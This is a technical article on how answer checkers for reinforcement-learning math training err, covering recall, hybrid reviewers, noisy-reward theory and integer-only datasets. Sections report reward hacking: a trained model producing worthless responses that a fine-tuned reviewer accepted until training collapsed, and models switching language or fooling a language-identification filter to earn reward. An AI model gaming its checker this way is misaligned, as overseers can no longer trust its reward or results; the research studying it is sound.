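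The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses from the strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column comes from WebInstruct-Verified, a broader collection that includes physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
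| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on the mathematics sets and 0.98 or higher on WebInstruct-Verified.

The often-quoted average recall of 0.86 matches the figure for verl's checker alone. The average for all three checkers is about 0.91. The paper also gives an average of 0.92 for Math-Verify across responses from both long-reasoning models. The choice of checker therefore matters a good deal. On the mathematics sets, verl's checker rejected about one correct answer in seven, and Math-Verify rejected about one in fourteen.

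These results come from easy material. Huang and colleagues point out that the four mathematics sets contain only short answers, and that the builders of most of them chose problems that rules could easily check. Excluding complex answer forms did not remove the false negatives. For example, one problem asks how many points inside an n-sided polygon are intersections of its diagonals. The reference answer is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal, but a parser that doesn't know the notation may read `C_n^4` as a variable C with subscript n, raised to the fourth power.

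### Why recall falls as models get stronger

Math-Verify's recall was lower for the two long-reasoning models than for the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge.

Suppose a rule-based checker has a recall of 0.98 on the 80% of problems that are easy to check and 0.60 on the 20% that are hard to check. A weak model solves 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. Nearly all its correct answers are then easy to check, and the checker's overall recall is 0.97. A stronger model solves 95% and 70%, so a larger share of its correct answers are hard to check, and the same checker's recall falls to 0.92.

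If this explanation is right, a checker's recall can also fall during a single training run, because the model learns to solve harder problems. A measurement taken before the run would then overstate the checker's recall later in the run. Gupta and Joshi cite a related result, in which a checker that works without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

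But the stronger models in this comparison also reason differently and may format their answers differently. Comparing recall only on problems that all four models solved would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of writing style.

### Using a language model to review rejections

Huang and colleagues then built hybrid checkers like TinyV, in which a language model reviews the answers that Math-Verify rejects. For their main experiment, they chose DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that had not been specially trained as a checker.

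On its own, this model had an average recall of 0.76 on the four mathematics sets, against 0.93 for the rule-based Math-Verify, because small models can overthink straightforward cases. As a reviewer, it raised average recall to 0.96 but lowered average precision from 0.995 to 0.98.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the dataset. On DeepScaleR, the published rates imply that for every 1,000 correct answers, the hybrid accepts about 33 more correct answers than Math-Verify and 9 more wrong ones. On Skywork-OR1, where the rules missed the largest share of correct answers and the reviewer was least reliable, the hybrid accepts about 26 more correct answers and 33 more wrong ones.

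Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR using GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with Math-Verify and 57.3 with the hybrid checker, but training with the hybrid checker took 25.7% longer. TinyV's overhead is far smaller, probably because it outputs a single word, while the hybrid checker's model writes out its reasoning.

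A gain of 2.3 points is modest for experiments of this kind. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 3.2 points, but its score for the AMC competition came from one attempt per problem, while the revised version averages 32 attempts. Both versions report the best result from each run, which tends to overstate the performance of runs whose scores fluctuate.

The scorer matters as well. Huang and colleagues normally score the benchmarks with rules, but in the first version they also rescored them with GPT-4o:

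| Training checker | Minerva Math, scored by rules | Minerva Math, scored by GPT-4o | Six-benchmark average, scored by rules | Six-benchmark average, scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 37.5 | 53.3 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Hybrid | 41.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 60.4 |

The hybrid keeps an average lead of 2.0 points, but the order reverses on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. The rules had apparently rejected so many correct answers from the model trained with Math-Verify that it looked worse than the other model. Scoring errors can therefore lead an experiment on checker errors to the wrong conclusion.

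### A more accurate checker that ruined training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the reviewer by fine-tuning the same small model on about 20,000 examples of checking, keeping only those in which its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. They also tested two published checkers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B-Ia. The table gives average precision and recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The next column shows how often each model accepted deliberately deceptive wrong answers, averaged over 13 kinds.

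| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Deceptive answers accepted | Did the trained model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

Fine-tuning made the reviewer more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool. In training on DeepScaleR, the reward it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's grading of the model being trained showed no improvement. The model had learned to produce worthless responses that the reviewer accepted. Its benchmark accuracy then dropped, and training collapsed. The first version of the paper lists this run with an average of 58.1, about as high as the hybrid runs that did not collapse, because it reports the run's best result, which came before the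 collapse.

The rules in a hybrid checker offer no protection against this, since every wrong answer that they catch gets a second chance.

The fine-tuned reviewer also failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400. The benchmark average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone and 60.6 for a hybrid with general-verifier. On WebInstruct-Verified, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9%. It reached 41.4% with Math-Verify and 45.0% with general-verifier.

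The 3.6-point advantage of general-verifier over Math-Verify on that test amounts to about seven questions, so chance could explain it. But an advantage for general-verifier fits the recall figures. Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified, so a reviewer had more correct answers to recover there than on the mathematics sets.

Not all trained checkers fail this way. With xVerify-3B-Ia as the checker, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every step measured, up to step 550. xVerify-3B-Ia gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, which may have made it harder to fool. But the usual test on labelled answers would not have identified the bad checker in advance, since it did better on that test than the model Huang and colleagues had made it from.

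### The theory of random errors

Theoretical work on noisy rewards began with errors that strike at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers, which they write as

$$J = 1 - \rho_{-} - \rho_{+},$$

where ρ₋ is the share of correct answers it rejects and ρ₊ the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. In a simplified model of GRPO, let p be the probability of a wrong answer to some problem. It changes during training according to

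$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If J is above zero, p therefore falls towards zero, however noisy the checker. The errors affect how long this takes, not where it ends. If J is negative, p rises until the model is always wrong.

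False negatives especially slow the last part of training. They make the share of wrong answers, p, eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so reducing p by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which normally enlarges the penalty for a rare mistake, but false negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking.

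In experiments on Python programming, Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. The prediction that only training speed suffers has held up less well. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the accuracy gap caused by random errors persisted even with many more rollouts per problem. In another study, Gupta and Joshi limited training time and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, and they report losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Slower learning can lower the final score because real training always stops at some point.

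If the error rates are known, the training algorithm can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The "backward" correction replaces the observed reward with an estimate whose average is right. A correct answer earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one ρ₊, so the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_{+}}{1 - \rho_{-} - \rho_{+}}.$$

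For a checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer counts as 1.165 and a rejected one as −0.012, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. If J is small, dividing by J enlarges the random variation along with the signal.

These adjusted rewards would have no effect in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any change of this kind. The correction therefore has to come after that step. The "forward" correction adjusts the weights of the training updates rather than the rewards, and needs only the false negative rate. To estimate that rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules reject.

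Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 under artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains over plain rules were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Why errors tied to answer form are systematic

Egashira and colleagues call a checker's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on anything else about the problem or response. For example, a checker that can't read intervals makes systematic errors because it rejects correct intervals but not correct integers.

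If intervals make up 5% of the correct answers and the checker rejects all of them but makes no other mistakes, J is 0.95 for the dataset as a whole. The theory of random errors would predict a slight delay in learning. But J is 1 for the integer problems and 0 for the interval problems, so the equation predicts no learning on the interval problems. The corrections can't help there, because the backward formula would divide by zero and reweighting has no effect when every rollout already has an advantage of zero.

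A model can learn to leave out a full stop, but it can't turn a problem about an interval into one about an integer. The decimal-sum experiments by Egashira and colleagues mostly concern errors that a model can avoid. They trained each of their two models for 500 steps, with a different artificial error in the checker each time. The table shows the share of answers that were actually correct afterwards, on 500 new sums:

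| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct responses that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a different keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

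Most of the models trained with false negatives ended close to the accurately graded ones. The exception was OLMo3-7B, which finished almost nine points lower when it had to use `\[` to earn a reward. Even an avoidable formatting error can therefore lower a model's score substantially when the number of training steps is fixed.

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct response written in English. Almost all rewards were zero at first, but both models eventually improved because training could reinforce the correct responses that still earned a reward. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to write responses that the language-identification program misclassified.

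There is no such way out if the checker rejects every answer to a whole class of problems. Egashira and colleagues inferred the resulting plateau and did not include such a case in their experiments, although Gupta and Joshi list the plateau among the experimental findings.

### False positives can stall or reverse learning

The false positives harmed training far more. With the 10% margin, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, because the models had become good enough to get close to the right value. After that, almost every rollout earned the same reward, and training stalled well below the level reached with accurate grading.

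The two keywords had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. Responses with the first keyword were mostly correct, so rewarding it stalled learning without reversing it. The second was associated with a way of answering that produced arbitrary numbers. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would have given the responses containing that phrase. A positive value means that these responses tend to be more accurate than other rollouts for the same problem. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Common phrases with a positive value tended to stall learning, while common phrases with a negative value tended to make it collapse. Rare phrases with a negative value had little effect because the models stopped producing them early in training.

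The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. When Egashira and colleagues halved the margin to cover only answers above the correct value, or only those below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start but training went worse. The one-sided reward seems to have pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

The margin used in real checkers can be too wide for some tasks. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the decimal sums stalled at the 0.01% margin that `math_equal` uses, and collapsed at the wider ones. Long decimals make near misses unusually likely, but wrong answers to competition problems are seldom that close to the correct answer.

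Errors that arise naturally may be less dangerous than ones planted for an experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) concerns programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the errors barely reduced accuracy on new tasks, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Models exploit an error only if they happen to produce responses that trigger it, and here they apparently gained little by doing so.

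### How this favours simple answers

These results give dataset builders a reason to prefer rule-based checkers, and therefore problems with simple answers. A rule-based checker mostly makes false negatives, which delay learning or prevent it on some problems. A model-based checker can make false positives that ruin the whole training run, including training on integer problems that rules would have graded well.

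If training uses only a rule-based checker, dropping interval problems that the checker always rejects does not reduce what the model learns. The model learns less only in comparison with training that uses a checker able to grade intervals.

Checkers that send the rules' rejections to a language model may well be safe enough to use. Three of the four language models that Huang and colleagues tried in this role remained reliable during training. A builder could limit the risk further by sending a rejection to the model only when the reference answer has a form that the rules can't read, so that the rules alone would judge integer answers. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 would have been poor datasets for testing it because their answers are short. Aggarwal and colleagues built Principia from problems with the answer forms that such datasets lack.

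## Training sets that keep only integer answers

Whole numbers are the easiest answers to check, and some dataset builders leave out or rewrite any problem that has another kind of answer. A widely used example is DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 training problems published with a variant of GRPO. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, collected the problems from the web and from competition sites, where the answers were a mixture of numbers, formulas and expressions. They doubted that rules could parse all of these reliably, so they adopted integer answers, following the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

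### Turning 11 − 6√2 into 19

A language model did the rewriting in four steps. It identified the form of the original answer, rewrote the question to ask for a number built from the parts of that form, solved the new question, and gave the resulting integer. In the example that Yu and colleagues print, the original problem asks for the smallest possible x if

$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0.$$

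Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2. The smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The rewritten question adds that the answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and asks for k + m + n. The new answer is 11 + 6 + 2 = 19, which a checker can compare without algebra.

However, the original answer printed in the paper, 11 − 2√6, is wrong. It is about 6.1, while the correct value is about 2.5. The 6 and the 2 are swapped, which leaves the sum at 19. The model took k, m and n from the stored answer instead of solving the original problem, so it did not correct the mistake. Other mistakes would change the sum. If the stored answer had been 11 − 6√3, the new reference answer would have been 20, and the checker would have rejected every correct response.

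Yu and colleagues say that most of the rewritten problems were satisfactory, but they give no error rate. Their training algorithm limits the harm from bad rewrites by discarding any problem whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If the reference answer is wrong, usually every rollout fails, so the problem wastes computing time but does not affect the model.

### What the rewriting loses

Swapping two terms doesn't change their sum, so the swap that left the reference answer correct would also hide a model's mistake. A model that wrongly finds the smallest x to be 11 − 2√6 still answers 19 and gets the full reward. Another rewritten problem asks for the volume of a tetrahedron in the form k/m and wants k + m. The volume is 3/4, so the answer is 7, but a model that got 4/3 would also answer 7. These false positives are probably uncommon, because most wrong answers won't have the right total.

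A correct solution can also lead to the wrong integer. Since 6√2 equals 3√8, 2√18 and √72, and the question requires only that k, m and n are integers, k + m + n could be 19, 22, 31 or 84. Models probably simplify the root without being asked. Competition authors prevent this ambiguity by adding a condition. One problem reproduced in *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hard problems with integer answers, asks for a length in the form (a − √b)/c and specifies that c is prime, so a solver can't double the top and bottom of the fraction and get a different sum.

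Rewriting can also make a problem easier. The new version of the circle problem reveals that the answer contains a square root, which a model had to work out in the original. A model that gets x = 3 can therefore infer that it may have made a mistake. It could also estimate x as 2.5147 and search for small integers k, m and n that fit, without deriving the exact value.

Some answers have no natural integer code. The continuous functions with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) are f(x) = cx for any real c, so there is no finite list of values to add up. An author could specify f(1) = 3 and ask for f(10), which is 30, but a model can get 30 by guessing that f is a straight line, without working out whether there are other solutions. Only if the number of solutions is finite can the author ask for that number instead. One MATH-Beyond problem does this for functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1, …,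 16} that satisfy two conditions, and the answer is 12,066. A count is a better test of completeness because missing one solution changes it.

Intervals are easier to encode, but the encoding loses information. For example, adding the endpoints gives 1 for both (0, 1) and [0, 1]. The question would also have to reveal that the answer is an interval.

### An integer-only rule and its stated reason

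In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept only problems with integer answers when training a 14-billion-parameter model that writes and runs Python code as it reasons. They explain that checkers such as Prime Verifier and "math_verifier" (presumably Math-Verify) cannot reliably recognise that (a + b)(b + c)(c + a) and (a + c)(c + b)(b + a) are equivalent.

This example is surprising because SymPy puts terms and factors into a consistent order, as SymPy developer Aaron Meurer confirms in the mailing-list discussion *Respecting Tradition* (Bolle, 2022). If someone enters the two products from *rStar2-Agent* with explicit multiplication signs, SymPy stores them as the same object, so even its simplest comparison accepts them.

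If the checkers did reject this pair, something probably went wrong before the comparison. The cause may be a missing multiplication sign, since Python reads `(a+b)(b+c)` as a function call and raises an error unless the checker inserts the sign first. A checker might also have a rule that stops it from sending such expressions to SymPy. A developer could fix either fault in the surrounding code without excluding problems whose answers are expressions.

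The integer rule doesn't depend on this example. Huang and colleagues' example, `C_n^4`, would have supported the rule better because parsers can easily misread that notation.

Shang and colleagues began with over 100,000 problems, including 17,000 from DAPO, 93,000 from the Art of Problem Solving forums and 937 from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Cleaning reduced the total to 42,000. They removed forum problems with answers such as "The limit does not exist" and "Perimeter=54cm, Area=180cm²". They then had Qwen3-32B attempt each problem 16 times and kept it only if at least two attempts gave an integer that matched the stored answer. They don't report how many problems failed because of their answer form and how many because of a wrong or unconfirmed answer.

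Two matches are good evidence that a stored answer is right, because separate attempts rarely produce the same wrong integer. But requiring them also removes difficult problems. If Qwen3-32B solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of at least two matches in 16 attempts is 49%. At a success rate of 5%, the chance is 19%.

Even some purely numerical answers could make the checker time out, so Shang and colleagues removed Project Euler problems with answers such as 6.5e27330467, a number with more than 27 million digits.

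### Seven failures, and which ones integers prevent

Mayilvahanan and colleagues had another reason to restrict answers to integers. They wanted to find problems that small open models can't solve even in 1,024 attempts. A checker that rejects every correct answer to a problem makes it look unsolvable, so selecting unsolved problems also selects checker errors. If a checker did this to one in 1,000 of the 34,515 problems left after the first filters, about 35 would wrongly look unsolvable, a large number next to the 181 in the finished benchmark.

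To find out what goes wrong, they examined a model's responses to problems from another collection, NuminaMath-1.5, and identified seven failure modes. The last column of the table gives the number of training and evaluation programs, out of eight, that have the fault at least partly:

| Mode | What the checker does | Reference answer | Model's response | Programs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
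| F1 | Reads only one of several values | 5 or 13 | x = 5 or 13 | 8 |
| F2 | Takes an intermediate result | 150 | 50, then 100, then 150 | 6 |
| F3 | Replaces a correct value with a later wrong one | 42 | 42, later 84 | 5 |
| F4 | Ignores a correction | 25 | 20, corrected to 25 | 4 |
| F5 | Insists on a particular order | 3,4,5 | 5,3,4 | 7 |
| F6 | Needs an introductory phrase | 4 | 4 in a box, without "Answer:" | 2 |
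| F7 | Needs the full text of an option | C)1000 | The answer is C | 8 |

Restricting the reference answers to integers prevents F1 and F5, because there is no second value to miss and no order to get wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues prevented F7 by removing multiple-choice questions. They prevented all three faults by changing the dataset, so a checker with these faults would still make the same mistakes on other datasets.

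The other four are extraction faults. The program takes the wrong number from the response in F2, F3 and F4, and finds no answer in F6. The reference answers in these examples are already integers, so an integer rule makes no difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to allow for these faults in their own checking code.

It isn't obvious that F3 should count as a checker error. For F2, they say only the final value should count, but for F3 they would accept any correct value in a box, even if the model later boxed a different one. The lenient rule makes sense when the aim is to find problems a model can't solve, since it reduces the risk of wrongly calling a problem unsolved. In training, however, it would let a model earn a reward by boxing several guesses.

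The benchmark's candidates came from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, which together supplied 53,682 problems. DAPO's answers were already integers, so the integer rule affected only DeepScaleR. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed questions that were multiple-choice, contained Chinese characters or referred to a figure. All these filters together removed 19,167 problems, or 36%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't report how many problems each filter removed, so the number removed for their answer form alone is unknown.

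### Correct integers that checkers reject

A checker for integers can be very simple. By default, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), adapted from the DAPO reward code in verl, takes the text after the last "Answer:" in the final 300 characters of a response. It then removes spaces, various units and the commas in large numbers, and tests, without using SymPy, whether the remaining text is identical to the reference answer.

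With these settings, a response that puts 36 in a box but never writes "Answer:" gets no credit, which is failure F6. The code would also reject the bold line `**Answer: 36**` and the sentence "Answer: 36." because it doesn't remove the closing asterisks or the full stop from the number. A model can learn to avoid such formats during training, but they can still distort any measurement made beforehand.

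Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, had this problem with a task that seems ideal for automatic checking. Each question gives a range of integers, describes how to filter and transform them, and asks for a single integer such as their sum or median. A program computes the reference answers, so they are not in doubt. To compare GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct responses, Chaudhry first sorted the questions by how often the untrained model got them right.

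The original extraction rule required a line in exactly the form "Answer: 36" and rejected common variations such as bold type. Among 49,600 responses, it marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong. It also labelled 2,843 questions as hard, although the model had answered 678 of them correctly in a format that the rule didn't accept. Discarding the hard questions would have removed those 678 as well.

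Chaudhry replaced the rule before training any models. The new version takes the last integer on an answer line. If there is no such line, it takes an integer from a box, and if there is no boxed integer either, it takes the last integer anywhere in the response. The share of responses without an extracted answer fell from 37.1% to 0.9%. The old rule had extracted no answer from about 18,400 of the 49,600 responses but had missed only 3,326 correct answers, so most of those 18,400 responses must have been wrong.

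Formatting still affected the scores after this change. In a control run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating an explicit final answer within the length limit, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% on randomly sampled responses, but fell from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always chose the most probable next token. Although this was a single run, it suggests that some of the measured improvement on integer problems could come from learning to state a final answer within the length limit.

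Very large integers can also cause false positives. The largest answer in MATH-Beyond is 1,000,000,000,004, the numerator of a probability involving twelve events. A model that wrongly treats the events as independent would get 1,000,000,000,000, which a checker with the 0.01% margin described earlier would accept. The margin is at fault, since the three other checkers Xin tested rejected every off-by-one answer, whatever its size.

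### Strong AIME scores and what they leave out

These remaining problems are much easier to fix than those with intervals or families of functions. A developer can remove a few more characters, search for answers in several places and compare integers exactly. The training algorithm then gets less noisy rewards, and the checker needs no computer algebra or second language model.

Integer-answer problems are also plentiful. *ReDiPPO* (2026) combines DAPO's problems with 40,188 integer-answer problems from DeepMath-103K, which is only about 39% of that dataset but more than twice the size of DAPO-Math-17K. Fewer problems can be enough for an experiment, as in *LoGRA* (2026), which uses 7,500 from DAPO.

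Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on their converted problems, and it scored 50% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model scored 47%. A run with ordinary GRPO scored only 30%, and Yu and colleagues attribute the other 20 points to changes in the algorithm. They didn't compare training on the converted problems with training on the originals, so their results show that a model can train well on problems with integer answers, but not that the conversion helped.

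The results for rStar2-Agent are stronger. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025. After 510 training steps, which took less than a week, its scores were close to those of leading reasoning models from early 2025:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStar2-Agent-14B | 80.6% | 69.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 44.4% |
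| o3-mini (medium) | 79.6% | 77.0% | 53.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 65.8% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Because AIME's answers are also all integers, a model's AIME score would not show whether training on integer answers had made it worse at finding intervals or complete families of functions. The score may even overstate the benefit of such training. Many AIME questions ask for sums like k + m + n, so a model trained on DAPO's rewritten problems has practised the test's format as well as the mathematics.

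HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a somewhat broader test because its answers can be fractions or expressions with roots. The integer-trained model scored 17.1 points lower on HMMT than on AIME 2025, a smaller drop than o3-mini's 24.0 points or DeepSeek-R1's 25.6. Of the other models in the table, only DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a smaller drop. If training on integer answers had seriously damaged the model's ability to give other numerical answers, its drop would probably have been larger. But the two contests also differ in difficulty and subject matter, and HMMT questions mostly ask for a single value, so the comparison provides little evidence about answers that are sets or functions.

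The same limitation applies to MATH-Beyond's results on reinforcement learning. A model trained on DeepScaleR solved only 5% of the 115 problems that its starting model had failed in 1,024 attempts, and a larger model, Skywork-OR1, solved 21% of 99 such problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly refine abilities a model already has. That may be true in general, but the benchmark can't be used to test whether rewarding other kinds of answers would teach a model something new, because all its problems have integer answers and most of the models tested were trained on answers that are easy to check.

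A direct test would be to train one model on DAPO's rewritten problems and another on the originals, using a checker that can grade both, and then test both models on several answer forms. Yu and colleagues had the original answers but didn't run this experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison of answer formats in their work on Principia.

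## Filters that remove problems by type, length or model agreement

Other dataset builders keep problems whose answers are fractions, roots or expressions, but remove individual problems based on the type of question, the length of the reference answer, or the results when a model tries to solve them. The loss of sound problems is harder to measure for these filters than for an integer-only rule, because the same step often removes both broken problems and sound ones that are hard to check.

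*BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes how Big-Math, the dataset in which Prime Verifier rejected many correct answers, was built. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier run of the same pipeline, so the two are not independent cases. *Magistral* (2025) covers the data for the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *MIROMIND-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) each describe training a family of open reasoning models. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers work on questions about images, some of them mathematical.

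| Dataset | Rules that can depend on the answer | Problems before | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues | No multi-part, proof, multiple-choice, yes/no or true/false questions; exactly one boxed answer; solved at least once by a model | 643,374 | 251,122, of which 47,010 are rewritten multiple-choice questions |
| Omni-MATH part of *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* | The same question types | 4,428 | 2,478 |
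| *Magistral* | No multi-part or proof questions; neither too easy nor never solved | 699,000 | 501,000 after format rules, 38,000 after difficulty rules |
| AceReason-Nemotron, Chen and colleagues | No multi-part, proof or multiple-choice questions; no "overly long or complex answers"; majority answer passes the checker | Not stated | About 49,000 |
| MiroMind-M1, Li and colleagues | No proofs; no answer over 20 characters; some but not all of five attempts accepted | About 1 million | 62,118 |
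| Skywork-OR1, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | No proofs; Math-Verify can re-extract the answer; some but not all of 16 attempts accepted | Not stated | About 105,000 before the difficulty rule |
| Vero, Sarch and colleagues | No multi-value answers, irreducible expressions or unsupported notation | Over 250 candidate datasets | 600,000 |

### Multi-part questions and proofs

A multi-part question asks for separate answers, such as the equation of an ellipse and then the smallest area of a quadrilateral inside it. Albalak and colleagues used text patterns and a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to find multi-part questions and proof problems. They refined the prompts by inspecting 100 flagged and 100 unflagged problems at a time, until the filters caught over 98% of their targets.

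Big-Math's filters flagged 87,984 multi-part questions, 40,509 proofs and 117,018 multiple-choice questions. These groups overlap heavily, and not every flagged problem was removed. Of the 12,000 problems that came from MATH, the filters flagged 9,714, mostly as near-duplicates of problems elsewhere, but the finished dataset still includes 9,257 of the 12,000.

An answer-equivalence checker cannot grade a proof, because a proof has no final answer, but a checker that handled lists could compare the answers to a multi-part question in order. Albalak and colleagues say that they assumed "a very simple verifier" throughout, and that better extraction and checking would let a future version include many more problems.

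None of the type rules mentions sets or intervals. The multi-part filter's prompt includes a question asking for the range of an angle θ as an example of what to keep. Another sample problem from Big-Math asks for the angles at which a parabola crosses the x-axis, and its reference answer is "3π/4 and π/4". This is why Xu and colleagues could find intervals and pairs of roots among Prime Verifier's mistakes.

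Such answers could still be excluded indirectly. NuminaMath, a large public collection that supplied most of the candidates, has no separate answer field, so the builders took each answer from the box in the worked solution. They removed every problem whose solution didn't have exactly one box. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, 7.7% of NuminaMath's roughly 860,000 entries, or about 66,000 problems, have more than one box. Many of these must be multi-part questions, but the rule also removes a problem whose solution boxes x = 1 and x = 2 separately, even though it would keep the same problem if both roots were in one box.

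The text patterns may also flag too many questions. In the MATH problems, they flagged 2,734 questions as multi-part, while the language model flagged about 20. One pattern looks for "(1)" followed later by "(2)". A question that mentions f(1) and then f(2) contains those characters, so unless the pattern makes an exception, it would flag many questions about functions. Albalak and colleagues say that their filters are deliberately stricter than necessary and that problems could be recovered from the multi-part filter.

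### What the Omni-MATH cut consists of

Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, shrinks from 4,428 problems to 2,478. Strict rules about answers appear to account for this 44% loss, which can be examined more closely using the published counts.

A general clean-up first removed 768 problems, using rules about duplicates, language, hyperlinks and overlap with a test set rather than the type of answer. The strict filter then removed 1,182. Big-Math also gives a total of 1,182 for the same collection, made up of 467 multi-part questions, 207 proofs, 481 questions with a fixed choice of answers and 378 near-duplicates. Some problems fall into more than one group. A checker for lists of answers might therefore have kept at most 467 of the 1,950 problems removed, or 24%.

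Format filtering in *Magistral* removed 198,000 problems, or 28%, but this total includes incomplete problems and doubtful answers as well as proofs and multi-part questions, so the number removed for each reason can't be determined. Mistral rewrote the multiple-choice questions instead of dropping them. AceReason-Nemotron's rules exclude problems with long or complex answers, as well as problems that refer to figures, contain text in other languages or are very short. Chen and colleagues give no count for any single rule.

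Problems removed for missing figures are the easiest to distinguish from those removed for their answer form. Big-Math dropped 625 competition problems, 13% of one source, whatever form their answers took, because the questions contained drawing code that a model would probably need to see as a picture.

### A limit of 20 characters

Li and colleagues remove any problem whose reference answer is longer than 20 characters. They explain that some answers must be sentences, and the checker requires an exact string match, so it rejects correct answers that are worded slightly differently.

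The number of characters is a crude test for this. If the limit applies to the LaTeX as typed, without spaces, it has the following effects:

| Answer | As typed | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines through the origin | `f(x)=cx` | 7 | Kept |
| 11 − 6√2 | `11-6\sqrt{2}` | 12 | Kept |
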